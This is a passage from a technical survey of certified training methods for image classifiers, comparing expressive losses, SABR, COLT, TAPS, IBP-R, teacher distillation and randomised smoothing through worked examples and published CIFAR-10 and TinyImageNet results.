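Exp-IBP: L_adv^(1−α) · L_cert^α

MTL stands for multi-task learning, because the formula treats resistance to attacks and provable robustness as two tasks. CC stands for convex combination, a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Exp refers to the exponents.

All three losses meet the conditions at α = 0 and α = 1, as substitution shows. For α between 0 and 1, the argument differs slightly for each loss.

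The MTL-IBP loss equals L_adv + α(L_cert − L_adv). The certified loss L_cert is never smaller than the adversarial loss L_adv, so the MTL-IBP loss increases linearly from L_adv to L_cert as α goes from 0 to 1.

For CC-IBP, the attacked input lies in the box, so each of its margins is at least IBP's lower bound. As α grows, each averaged margin falls from the attack's value to the bound. Cross-entropy is continuous and rises whenever a margin falls, so the loss rises continuously with α.

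The logarithm of Exp-IBP is (1 − α) ln L_adv + α ln L_cert, which has the same form as MTL-IBP and also rises in a straight line. Exponentiating keeps the order. This argument needs both losses to be positive, and cross-entropy always is. (If the attack and the bound give the same loss, all three mixtures stay constant.)

On the hand-worked network, the attack's margin is 0.5 and the IBP bound on the margin is −0.5, which give losses of 0.474 and 0.974. At α = 0.5, CC-IBP averages the two margins to 0, which gives a loss of ln 2 = 0.693. MTL-IBP averages the two losses to get 0.724, and Exp-IBP takes their geometric mean, which is 0.680.

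| α | MTL-IBP | CC-IBP | Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (adversarial loss) | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| 0.1 | 0.524 | 0.513 | 0.509 |
| 0.5 | 0.724 | 0.693 | 0.680 |
| 0.9 | 0.924 | 0.913 | 0.906 |
| 1 (certified loss) | 0.974 | 0.974 | 0.974 |

With the same weights, the MTL-IBP loss is always at least as large as the CC-IBP and Exp-IBP losses. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the attack loss and the certified loss. CC-IBP averages the margins first and then computes the loss, which can't give a larger value because cross-entropy is a convex function of the margins. Exp-IBP takes a weighted geometric mean of the two losses, which never exceeds their weighted arithmetic mean.

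The gaps in this table are small, but they can become much larger when the bounds are loose. Suppose the attack leaves a margin of 10, IBP's bound is −10, and α = 0.01. MTL-IBP gives a loss of 0.100, almost all of it from the bound. CC-IBP averages the margins to 9.8 and gives a loss of only 0.00006, and Exp-IBP gives 0.00005. Training with MTL-IBP therefore still tries to improve the bound for this image, while training with the other two almost ignores the image. The same α can thus have very different effects in different losses, which fits the values that De Palma and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10 at 2/255: 0.004 for MTL-IBP, 0.01 for CC-IBP and 0.095 for Exp-IBP.

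### When the mixed loss is not an upper bound

An expressive loss lies between a lower bound and an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so it may fall on either side of the worst-case loss itself. MTL-IBP is an upper bound for an image exactly when

α ≥ (worst-case loss − adversarial loss) / (certified loss − adversarial loss)

The right-hand side is the share of the gap between the two bounds that is due to the attack missing the true worst case. If the attack finds the true worst case, this share is zero and any α works. This is why no mixed loss in the table above is below the worst-case loss of 0.474.

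The other case occurs when the weight b of the second ReLU is reduced from 1 to 0.5. The worst case is still at x = 1, with a loss of 0.474, but an attack that starts to the left of zero ends at x = −1, where the margin is 1 and the loss is 0.313. IBP's bound on the margin is now 0, which gives a certified loss of 0.693. The MTL-IBP loss is then an upper bound on the worst-case loss only if α is at least 0.42. At α = 0.1 it is 0.351, so training would understate the worst-case loss on this image. In practice, nobody can check this condition during training because the worst-case loss is unknown.

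A certified loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value can prove robustness. If an image's certified loss is below ln 2 (0.693), every margin must be positive throughout the box, so the network with its current weights is robust there. A mixed loss below 0.693 does not prove this. For the original network at α = 0.5, for example, Exp-IBP gives 0.680 although IBP cannot certify the input. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) therefore calls the losses that recent methods optimise "unsound approximations" of the worst-case loss. A small α also does little to tighten the IBP bounds, so certifying the finished network may take a verifier that needs much more computation.

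The best α is not necessarily the one that brings the mixed loss closest to the worst-case loss. De Palma and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 images held out from training, estimating the worst-case loss by running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each margin. At 2/255, the networks with the lowest sum of ordinary and estimated worst-case loss had training losses above the estimate, and at 8/255 they had training losses below it. For CC-IBP and MTL-IBP, choosing α by closeness instead of by this sum lowered combined standard and certified accuracy on the test set by a small amount, between 0 and 2 points.

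### One training step

The three losses share almost all of their code. For a batch of images, one step runs as follows:

```
given: images x, labels y, weights θ
       bounding radius ε, attack radius ε_att
       K attack steps of size η, mixing weight α, penalty λ

x_adv ← PGD from a random start: K steps of size η, within ε_att of x

m_adv ← margins of the network at x_adv
m_IBP ← IBP lower bounds on the margins, for radius ε
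L_adv ← L(m_adv)
L_cert ← L(m_IBP)

MTL-IBP:  L_mix ← (1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_cert
CC-IBP:   L_mix ← L((1 − α) · m_adv + α · m_IBP)
Exp-IBP:  L_mix ← L_adv^(1 − α) · L_cert^α

update θ to lower the batch average of L_mix
    plus λ · (sum of the absolute values of θ)
```

De Palma and colleagues used these settings for CIFAR-10 and for TinyImageNet, a collection of 64 × 64 colour photographs in 200 classes:

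| Setting | α for MTL-IBP, CC-IBP, Exp-IBP | Attack steps | Attack radius | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 0.004, 0.01, 0.095 | 8 steps of 0.25ε | 4.2/255 | 160 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 step of 10ε | 8/255 | 260 |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.04 | 1 step of 10ε | 1/255 | 160 |

Only the 2/255 networks were trained with a multi-step PGD attack. The others used a single step, so "trained with PGD" would be a loose description of them. A step of 10ε has the same effect as any other step larger than 2ε, because the box is only 2ε wide and the projection puts every coordinate with a non-zero gradient on an edge. At 2/255, going from one step to eight reduced CC-IBP's verified error from 37.06% to 36.22% and increased training time from 10,800 to 17,700 seconds. At 8/255, eight steps were slightly worse than one.

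Adversarial training with single-step attacks sometimes fails suddenly, leaving a network that resists only those attacks. De Palma and colleagues saw no sign of this failure when they varied the step size, and speculate that the IBP term prevents it.

At 2/255, the bounds cover changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, but the attack can change each pixel by up to 4.2/255 to give it more influence. (SABR achieves something similar by shrinking its interval bounds before each ReLU.) The larger radius also means that the attacked image may lie outside the box that IBP covers, so the adversarial loss may exceed the certified loss.

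On the original hand-worked network, the same ratio of radii puts the attack at x = 2.1. The margin there is −0.6 and the loss is 1.037, which is higher than the certified loss of 0.974 for ε = 1. Raising α would then lower the mixed loss, but under the definition of expressivity the loss must increase with α. The 2/255 recipe therefore uses the expressive formulas without the proofs' guarantee. The wider attack may also help explain why the best training losses at this radius were above the estimated worst case.

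Training starts with one epoch on the ordinary loss. The radius then grows from 0 to its target over 80 epochs, and the learning rate drops twice near the end of training. α stays constant, unlike κ in the original IBP recipe. During the first 81 epochs, an extra penalty discourages the intervals from growing too quickly from layer to layer and balances active and inactive ReLUs.

The networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values using averages over the current batch. De Palma and colleagues take these averages from the attacked images, even when they compute the IBP bounds. The attack can therefore also affect the certified term, which the loss formulas don't show.

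These settings interact, so a value of α is hard to interpret by itself. For MNIST at ε = 0.3, De Palma and colleagues trained MTL-IBP with α = 0.08 at a training radius of 0.4. *CTBENCH* (2024), a library and benchmark for certified training, lists α = 0.5 as best for the same task at a training radius of 0.3.

### The original results

De Palma and colleagues trained CNN7, a network with five convolutional and two fully connected layers, and verified it by branch and bound with a limit of 1,800 seconds per image. The next table converts their accuracies into errors and adds the same networks' verified errors under verifiers that need less computation. "CROWN or IBP" means the better of the two bounds.

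| Setting | Loss | Standard error | Verified error: branch and bound | Verified error: CROWN or IBP | Verified error: IBP alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 19.89% | 36.76% | 48.65% | 100.00% |
| | CC-IBP | 19.91% | 36.22% | 47.63% | 100.00% |
| | Exp-IBP | 19.39% | 38.35% | 52.13% | 100.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 46.65% | 64.56% | 65.36% | 65.36% |
| | CC-IBP | 46.29% | 64.73% | 65.98% | 65.98% |
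| | Exp-IBP | 46.03% | 64.96% | 66.12% | 66.12% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 62.44% | 73.91% | 76.35% | 99.89% |
| | CC-IBP | 61.39% | 73.61% | 76.42% | 99.95% |
| | Exp-IBP | 61.29% | 73.82% | 77.04% | 99.99% |

All three networks were trained on IBP bounds, but at 2/255 IBP certifies none of the test images for any of them. Branch and bound certifies more than 60% of the images. Anyone who evaluated these networks with IBP alone would conclude that the training had failed.

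When the paper appeared in 2023, these results matched or beat the best published ones for ordinary ReLU networks. SortNet, a specialised architecture, had a much lower verified error of 59.61% at 8/255. MTL-IBP's improvement in verified error over plain IBP was much larger at 2/255 than at 8/255. At 2/255, the best plain IBP result that De Palma and colleagues list is 43.82%, about seven points above MTL-IBP, even though it comes from a wider network. At 8/255, plain IBP has a verified error of 65.03%, only 0.47 points above MTL-IBP. Standard error improves more at that radius, from 51.06% with plain IBP to 46.65% with MTL-IBP.

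Differences of a few tenths of a point at 8/255 are hard to interpret. Four CC-IBP runs with the same settings had verified errors from 64.66% to 65.27%, a wider range than the gap between the three losses in the table. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) also describes the expressive losses as reaching roughly the same certified robustness.

The TinyImageNet gains came partly from tuning. The best earlier verified error was 77.84%, and CC-IBP lowered it to 73.61%. When De Palma and colleagues tuned SABR in the same way, its verified error fell from a published 78.64% to 74.15%, close to the errors of their own three losses. They also chose their settings on the evaluation images, as was common in the field, so all these errors are probably somewhat too low. Kaulen and colleagues have since found better settings for MTL-IBP on several of these benchmarks.

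The results also suggest that Fan and Li abandoned the weighted sum too early. Their sum with equal weights is the same as MTL-IBP at α = 0.5, apart from a factor of two. With IBP as the verifier, it had a verified error of 73.78% in their experiments and 65.36% in those of De Palma and colleagues. The second figure is lower than AdvIBP's 66.57%. De Palma and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments to Fan and Li's layer-by-layer training and to their own better initialisation and regularisation.

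AD-CERT, a more recent method by Melis and colleagues, keeps the weighted sum but changes the attack term. It first trains a teacher network on attacks alone, then trains a student network so that its class probabilities on attacked images match the teacher's on the unperturbed images. This matching term replaces the adversarial loss, while the IBP term stays the same as in MTL-IBP. The teacher's probabilities give the student a finite target, whereas ordinary adversarial training can always lower its loss by making the margins larger. The new term is no longer a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so AD-CERT falls outside the definition of expressivity.

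In June 2026, AD-CERT had verified errors of 34.92% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 64.16% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 71.81% on TinyImageNet, using the CNN7 architecture and a branch-and-bound verifier. The TinyImageNet error is 2.10 percentage points lower than the original MTL-IBP result, but only 0.46 points lower than the MTL-IBP result from CTBENCH, the library on which Melis and colleagues built AD-CERT.

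## In what other ways do attacks enter certified training?

AD-CERT and the expressive losses combine a loss on an attacked image with a certified loss, so the attack is visible in the formula. According to *CTBENCH*, many certified training methods have PGD built in, but not all of them use it this way. Some, for example, use PGD to choose which part of the box IBP covers, or to search for harmful points inside a hidden layer. The names of these methods rarely show that they use an attack.

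### SABR: an attack that places the box

SABR, the method of Müller and colleagues, runs IBP over a small box instead of the whole allowed box, and PGD decides where the small box goes. For an image x, the loss takes four steps:

1. Set the radius of the small box to τ = λε, where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
2. Run PGD in the full box and keep the point with the highest loss.
3. If that point is closer than τ to any edge of the full box, move it inwards until it is not. This gives the centre of the small box, which now fits inside the full one.
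4. Run IBP on the small box and compute the cross-entropy from the margin bounds, as in plain IBP.

The formula contains no separate adversarial loss. SABR is the same as IBP at λ = 1, where the small box fills the full box. As λ approaches 0, the small box shrinks to the attacked point and SABR becomes adversarial training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* therefore classifies SABR as an expressive loss, with the size of the small box serving as α.

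On the hand-worked network, the full box is [−1, 1] and IBP's bound on the margin is −0.5, although the true worst margin is 0.5. If λ = 0.5 and PGD ends at x = 1, step 3 moves the centre to 0.5, so the small box is [0, 1]. The second ReLU outputs zero everywhere in this box, and IBP's bound is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which is exact. At λ = 0.75, the box is [−0.5, 1] and the bound drops to 0.

The branch-and-bound proof for this network used the same interval, [0, 1], as one of its two halves. A verifier must also check the other half, but SABR does not train on it. This is harmless here because the two halves are mirror images. In the earlier variant, where the second ReLU has weight 0.5, an attack that ends at x = −1 puts the small box at [−1, 0]. The SABR loss is then as far below the worst-case loss as the adversarial loss is.

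Müller and colleagues compared SABR with IBP, CROWN-IBP and two methods that also train on attacks, COLT and IBP-R. They took the other methods' figures from earlier publications. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR's verified error was 37.16%, which is 9.99 points below IBP's and 0.87 points below IBP-R's. At 8/255 it was 64.87%, only 0.16 points below IBP's. SABR therefore improves on IBP mainly at the small radius, where λ can be tiny. One of their networks for 2/255 used λ = 0.05, so its small boxes were a twentieth as wide as the full ones.

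The SABR paper also reports results for networks trained with λ from 0.0125 to 1, each checked with three verifiers. At λ = 1, the choice of verifier made little difference. As λ decreased, IBP soon certified far fewer images, while a branch-and-bound verifier at first certified more. SABR's results therefore depend on a computationally intensive verifier as well as on PGD.

*Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) extends the idea beyond classifiers to variational autoencoders, networks that compress images and reconstruct them. The training finds an adversarial example, then computes bounds over a box around it whose radius is one tenth of the attack radius. In preliminary CIFAR-10 tests at 8/255, this improved both baseline and certified performance, though baseline performance improved more.

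### COLT: attacks on one layer after another

PGD can also attack a network from a hidden layer instead of from the input image. If a verifier has bounded the layer's outputs, PGD can search inside that bounded region for the point that produces the highest loss after passing through the remaining layers. Balunovic and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, introduced a training method based on this idea, called convex layerwise adversarial training (COLT).

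COLT trains a network in stages. In the first stage, PGD perturbs the input image and all layers train on the result. COLT then freezes the first layer and computes a region that contains every output this layer can produce for the allowed perturbations. PGD searches this region for adversarial points, and the remaining layers train on them. Each later stage freezes one more layer and repeats the process.

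The regions are zonotopes, which can record linear dependence between neurons. In the hand-worked network, the two ReLUs receive x and −x. IBP would enclose them in a square, from −1 to 1 in each direction. A zonotope can be just the diagonal of that square, from (−1, 1) to (1, −1), so an attack inside it can't make both numbers 1 at once. After a ReLU, however, the zonotope usually contains some points that no allowed image produces, and the later layers have to withstand attacks there too.

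De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, write out COLT's objective. With t rising from 0 to 1 early in the stage, the loss for stage j is

t × [attack loss in region j + ρ × Σ max(0, −l) · max(0, u)] + (1 − t) × attack loss in region j − 1

plus a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. Here l and u are the bounds on the inputs of the next layer's ReLUs, and ρ is a weight that COLT sets separately for each stage. A ReLU adds to the sum only if its input can be either negative or positive. The gradual change in t avoids a sudden jump from one region to the next.

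Balunovic and Vechev reported that COLT had a standard error of 21.6% and a verified error of 39.5% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. They compared this with the best concurrent result, which had errors of 28.5% and 46.0%. Those rounded figures match the errors of the published CROWN-IBP network. At 8/255 COLT did much worse, with a verified error of 72.5%.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, attribute COLT's limits to the frozen layers. The attack's gradient never reaches the layers that produced the region, so these layers don't learn to make it smaller, and only the later layers learn to tolerate its imprecision. As a result, the finished network is hard to verify, and Balunovic and Vechev used a computationally intensive mixed-integer solver. Training is also slow, taking almost two days for a four-layer network.

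### TAPS: bounds first, attacks second

Mao and colleagues proposed TAPS, which splits the network into a feature extractor and a classifier but trains all the layers together. IBP carries the full input box through the feature extractor, and PGD then attacks the classifier inside the resulting box. IBP makes the box too large, PGD may miss the worst point in it, and the two errors partly cancel.

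If the split in the hand-worked network comes just before the ReLUs, PGD attacks the pair (z₁, z₂) in the square from −1 to 1. The margin is 1.5 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂). A ReLU with a negative input has zero gradient, so PGD moves only the coordinates that start out positive.

| Random start | PGD result | Margin | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates positive | Both reach 1 | −0.5 | 1/4 |
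| One positive | One reaches 1, the other stays negative | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| Both negative | No movement | 1.5 | 1/4 |

The average margin is 0.5, which equals the true worst case. The exact match is a coincidence, but the example shows that single estimates may fall on either side of the true value. If the split comes after the ReLUs, the classifier is linear, so PGD always reaches the corner (1, 1) and the margin is −0.5, the same as IBP's. TAPS is the same as IBP whenever the classifier contains no ReLUs.

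Joint training needs one more device. The feature extractor affects the attack only by moving the edges of the box, so the training has to decide how much of the gradient at the attacked point to pass back to each edge. Passing it back only when the point lies exactly on an edge would give most edges no gradient, and a tiny shift could turn the gradient on or off. Mao and colleagues use a smoother rule, the gradient connector. For a neuron with interval [l, u] and attacked value z, the share that goes to the lower edge is

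max(0, 1 − (z − l) / (0.5(u − l)))

This is 1 at the lower edge, 0.5 a quarter of the way up, and 0 from the middle up. The rule for the upper edge is the mirror image.

TAPS also runs a separate attack for each rival class and combines the worst margins in one loss, even if they come from different points. With one ReLU layer in the classifier, training on MNIST collapsed when all classes shared a single attack, reaching a standard accuracy of 31.47%, compared with 97.94% for separate attacks.

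Finally, Mao and colleagues multiply the TAPS loss by the ordinary IBP loss over the whole network. In their ablation on MNIST at ε = 0.3, the product gave a verified error of 6.38%, and verification took an average of 6.9 seconds per image. With the TAPS loss alone, the verified error was 82.50% on the test images the verifier reached within two days, and verification took 817 seconds per image. Standard accuracy barely fell, but the network was no longer practical to verify.

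Attack strength matters much less. With one restart, the verified error was 6.64% for a single attack step, 6.85% for 5 steps, 6.38% for 20 and 6.54% for 100. Plain IBP also had 6.85%. The differences are small and follow no clear trend, so there is little reason to prefer a long attack.

TAPS estimated the worst-case loss well. On a small MNIST network, Mao and colleagues found the exact worst cases with a mixed-integer solver. The mean error of SABR's loss estimates was about a sixth of IBP's, and that of TAPS was about a fifth of SABR's. But the better estimates did not reliably produce a better network. On CIFAR-10, TAPS had a verified error of 38.44% at 2/255, compared with SABR's 37.16%, and at 8/255 their verified errors were almost equal.

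STAPS combines the two methods. It first uses PGD to find an attacked image and places a small box around it, as in SABR. It then propagates the box to the split with IBP and runs PGD again inside the hidden layer. This lowered the verified error at 2/255 to 37.02%. On TinyImageNet, STAPS reached a verified error of 77.84%, which the expressive losses later improved on.

### Adversarial training with a penalty for loose bounds

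Another approach keeps ordinary adversarial training and uses the bounds only to make the network easier to verify. The main obstacle for a verifier is unstable ReLUs, whose inputs are positive for some allowed perturbations and negative for others. Branch and bound may have to split every one of them.

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, trained on PGD attacks and added a penalty for each ReLU:

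−tanh(1 + l · u)

Here l and u are interval bounds on the ReLU's input. If they have opposite signs, their product is negative and the penalty rises towards 1. If they have the same sign, the ReLU is stable and the penalty falls towards −1. Both ReLUs in the hand-worked network have bounds of −1 and 1, which gives a penalty of 0. A stable ReLU with bounds of 0.5 and 2.5 would have a penalty of about −0.98.

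The penalty doesn't depend on the image's label. Only the adversarial loss pushes the network to classify perturbed images correctly.

Xiao and colleagues also needed simpler measures to make verification practical. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, their verifier certified 19 of the first 100 images for a network with adversarial training alone, even with an hour per image. After they penalised large weights and removed very small ones, it certified 89.13% of the full test set in at most two minutes per image.

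To measure the effect of the stability penalty, they compared it with a control network that had the same adversarial training and the same simpler measures:

| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Without the stability penalty | With the stability penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 49.31% | 59.55% |
| PGD error | 68.72% | 73.22% |
| Verified error | 92.91% | 79.73% |
| Unstable ReLUs per image | 665.9 | 54.2 |

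The verified error fell by 13.18 points while the other two errors rose. For the network trained with the penalty, the verifier found successful perturbations for 77.26% of the images, so the network's true robust error lies between 77.26% and 79.73%. The control network's true robust error could be anywhere from 68.72% to 92.91%, because the verifier often ran out of time. The penalty made the network much easier to verify, but may also have made it less robust. At 2/255, the verified error fell only from 54.47% to 54.07%.

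Both networks were trained with PGD, so the experiment doesn't measure what the attack contributed. Xiao et al. compared their networks with three certified defences, by Wong et al., Dvijotham et al. and Mirman et al. All three had lower verified errors at 8/255, although two used the slightly smaller radius of 7.65/255.

IBP-R (De Palma et al., 2022) replaces this penalty with one that matches how later verifiers work. A common linear relaxation encloses an unstable ReLU in a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The triangle's area is ½ · |l| · u, and a smaller area usually means tighter bounds. IBP-R computes l and u with IBP and sums the areas over the whole network. In the hand-worked network, each triangle has an area of 0.5, so the sum is 1.

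IBP-R attacks a box with at least 1.6 times the test radius, on the theory that a network that is robust by a wide margin is easier to verify. The expressive losses also use a larger attack box at 2/255. If the attack in IBP-R succeeds on an image, training drops the area penalty for that image, because a proof of robustness there is unlikely. PGD therefore affects both terms of the IBP-R loss.

De Palma and colleagues compared IBP-R mainly with COLT. At 2/255, IBP-R had a slightly lower verified error (38.03% against 39.5%) and trained in less than a third of the time. At 8/255, it performed about as well as COLT and trained in a little over half the time.

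The published CIFAR-10 results for all these designs are as follows:

| Method | 2/255: standard error | 2/255: verified error | 8/255: standard error | 8/255: verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 33.16% | 47.15% | 51.06% | 65.03% |
| CROWN-IBP | 28.48% | 46.03% | 53.71% | 66.62% |
| COLT | 21.6% | 39.5% | 48.3% | 72.5% |
| IBP-R | 21.81% | 38.03% | 48.57% | 72.13% |
| SABR | 20.76% | 37.16% | 47.62% | 64.87% |
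| TAPS | 24.91% | 38.44% | 50.24% | 64.90% |
| STAPS | 20.24% | 37.02% | 47.18% | 65.35% |

The figures come from several papers with different verifiers and training schedules, so gaps of a point or less mean little. At 2/255, every method with a built-in attack has a verified error at least 6.5 points lower than IBP and CROWN-IBP. At 8/255 that advantage disappears, and COLT and IBP-R fall well behind. SABR, TAPS and STAPS train on IBP bounds on the network's outputs, but COLT and IBP-R don't. That may explain the difference, though the methods also differ in other ways that can't be separated using the table.

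### Attacks through a teacher network

Two methods from 2026 involve a second network. In knowledge distillation, a student network learns both to predict the labels and to imitate a teacher network. If the teacher was trained on PGD attacks, those attacks influence the student's weights, even though the final proof doesn't involve the teacher.

CC-Dist, the method in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, first trains a teacher with a 10-step PGD attack. The student has the same architecture and trains on the CC-IBP loss plus a distillation term. That term compares the student's features, meaning the values that enter the last layer, with a target h_T, the teacher's features for the unperturbed image.

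The student's features depend on the perturbation, so CC-Dist treats them as CC-IBP treats the margins. For each feature i, it averages the value at the attacked image with the IBP bounds:

low_i = (1 − α) × attacked value + α × IBP lower bound

high_i = (1 − α) × attacked value + α × IBP upper bound

The distillation term is then

Σᵢ max( (low_i − h_T,i)², (high_i − h_T,i)² )

At α = 0 it measures only the distance between the attacked student and the teacher. At α = 1 it is an upper bound on the largest distance any allowed perturbation can cause. For example, suppose a feature is 2 at the attacked image, has IBP bounds of 0 and 4, and should match a teacher value of 1. At α = 0.5, averaging the attacked value with each bound gives 1 and 3. Their squared distances from the teacher value are 0 and 4, so this feature adds the larger one, 4, to the sum. It would add 1 at α = 0 and 9 at α =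 1.

The main comparison is with CC-IBP, which also trains on attacks, so the difference measures the effect of the teacher and not of adding PGD. The errors are averages over six training runs:

| Benchmark | CC-IBP: standard error | CC-IBP: verified error | CC-Dist: standard error | CC-Dist: verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 20.17% | 36.49% | 18.41% | 35.57% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 45.87% | 65.11% | 44.82% | 64.95% |
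| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 58.69% | 73.55% | 56.14% | 72.39% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 73.59% | 86.44% | 71.38% | 85.88% |

The 95% confidence intervals overlap only for the verified error at 8/255. Elsewhere the teacher helped, usually lowering standard error more than verified error. Adding a teacher to SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R lowered their verified errors at 2/255 by 0.79, 0.88 and 0.90 points, but only the MTL-IBP gain exceeded the variation between runs. At 8/255, the teacher did not lower verified error for SABR or MTL-IBP.

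At 2/255, the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images for the teacher, compared with 64.4% for the student. The teacher had a lower error on unperturbed images, 11.77% against the student's 18.45%. Teachers trained without attacks produced worse students, so the teacher's PGD training matters.

A robust teacher does not by itself make the student robust, so attacks on the student matter too. Melis and colleagues removed the IBP term from several distillation methods and measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. A student trained to match a PGD-trained teacher on unperturbed images only had an AutoAttack error of 69.28% at 2/255, compared with 27.59% for the teacher, and 99.48% at 8/255. When the student had to match the teacher while under attack, its errors were 26.38% and 58.36%, close to the teacher's.

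AD-CERT adds an IBP loss to this last kind of matching. Unlike CC-Dist, it applies the bounds only to the student's outputs. Melis and colleagues compared the two methods in a common setup with the same teachers, training code and verifier:

| Benchmark | AD-CERT: standard error | AD-CERT: verified error | CC-Dist: standard error | CC-Dist: verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 20.79% | 34.80% | 18.96% | 40.20% |
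| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46.51% | 64.40% | 45.68% | 65.45% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 58.62% | 72.32% | 56.21% | 76.43% |

At 2/255, AD-CERT's verified error is 5.40 points lower than that of the CC-Dist rerun. But the published CC-Dist network had a verified error of 35.40%, 4.80 points lower than the rerun. Compared with the published network, AD-CERT's verified error is less than one point lower, and its standard error is higher.

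Melis and colleagues reran CC-Dist with AD-CERT's settings. They say that the most important of these match CC-Dist's original settings and that the main remaining difference is the teacher. They acknowledge that further tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher might narrow the gap. A distillation result may therefore depend on how the teacher was trained, even though the teacher doesn't appear in the results table.

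### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without bounding any neurons. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all and returns the most common class. If that class wins clearly enough, a theorem guarantees that no perturbation up to a certain size can change the answer. This size is usually measured by Euclidean length, not by the largest coordinate. The program estimates the vote from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), Salman and colleagues adapted an attack to target this vote instead of a single prediction, and trained the underlying network on the images it found. Their classifiers were provably robust to Euclidean perturbations on more CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images than those from any earlier method. The guarantee makes classification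 about 100 times slower, according to Mao and colleagues.

### Where each method attacks and what it bounds

The last column of the table shows whether each method would still be the same without its attack. If not, a run without PGD tests a different method, often plain IBP.

| Method | Place of the attack | Place of the bound during training | Can PGD be switched off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | None in the printed loss, but the 68.44% network needed one | Outputs, over the full box | Yes |
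| CROWN-IBP | None in the printed loss | Outputs, over the full box | Nothing to switch off |
| AdvIBP | Image, then the outputs of frozen layers | Outputs | No, IBP remains |
| MTL-IBP, CC-IBP, Exp-IBP | Image | Outputs, over the full box | No, IBP remains |
| SABR | Image, to place a small box | Outputs, over the small box | No, a box centred on the image gives IBP with a smaller radius |
| COLT | Image, then a bounded region in a hidden layer | Frozen layers and the next layer's ReLU inputs | No |
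| TAPS | Bounded region in a hidden layer | First part of the network, and outputs through the IBP factor | No, IBP remains |
| STAPS | Image, then a bounded region in a hidden layer | As in TAPS, but over a small box | No |
| ReLU stability | Image | ReLU inputs | Yes, the penalty works with any training loss, but the reported networks used PGD |
| IBP-R | Image, over an enlarged box | ReLU inputs | No, the attack also controls the penalty |
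| CC-Dist | Image, for both teacher and student | Student's features and outputs | No |
| AD-CERT | Image, for both teacher and student | Student's outputs | No |
| Adversarially trained smoothing | Image, against the smoothed vote | None, the certificate comes from sampling | No, ordinary randomised smoothing remains |

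## Why can training on attacks lower the verified error?

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP puts 99.6% of the weight on the attack loss, and its verified error is far below that of pure IBP. This is surprising because verifiers compute bounds, which suggests that training on bounds alone would give the lowest verified error. An attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and a network can reduce its loss under attack without becoming easier to verify.

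The usual explanation is that pure IBP over-regularises the network, constraining it more than robustness requires. The attack term loosens this constraint, and a complete verifier then proves the robustness that IBP's bounds miss. The evidence for this explanation is good at 2/255. At 8/255 the attack term mostly lowers the standard error, and the gain that Zhang and colleagues credited to PGD in the early IBP network probably had another cause.

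### What IBP training rules out

The hand-worked network has the margin 1.5 − a·ReLU(x) − b·ReLU(−x). At x = 0 and ε = 1, it is robust whenever a and b are both below 1.5, but IBP certifies it only if a + b is below 1.5. For positive a and b, the robust networks fill a square in the (a, b) plane, and the ones IBP can certify fill half of it.

The other half may contain the networks we want. Suppose inputs at x = 3 and x = −3 belong to the other class. Robustness at x = 3 requires a negative margin everywhere from 2 to 4, so a must be above 0.75. By symmetry, robustness at x = −3 requires b above 0.75. Then a + b is above 1.5, so IBP can't certify x = 0. Replacing 1.5 with another constant doesn't help, because all the conditions scale with it.

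With a = b = 1 the network is robust at all three inputs, and branch and bound can prove it with a single split at x = 0. IBP can certify at most two of the three, whatever the weights. If the other class is at 1.8 and −1.8 instead, any network that IBP certifies at x = 0 misclassifies at least one of those inputs even without a perturbation, so requiring tight bounds can raise the standard error.

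An attack on the network with a = b = 1 finds no errors at any of the three original inputs, so adversarial training doesn't push a and b strongly away from these values. A small certified loss term can then keep the bounds tight enough for branch and bound to succeed.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) studies this restriction in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no ReLUs. It derives the exact conditions on the weights under which IBP bounds have no slack, and argues that these conditions regularise the network strongly enough to explain the loss of accuracy.

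For example, suppose a network has hidden values x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ and outputs their sum, 2x₁. If each input can change by at most ε, the output can change by at most 2ε. IBP gives each hidden value a radius of 2ε and the output a radius of 4ε, because it treats the hidden values as independent even though x₂ cancels in their sum. For IBP's bounds to be exact, no two paths from an input to an output may cancel, but cancellation is a natural way for a network to keep harmless input changes from affecting its output.

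### Which errors the attack removes

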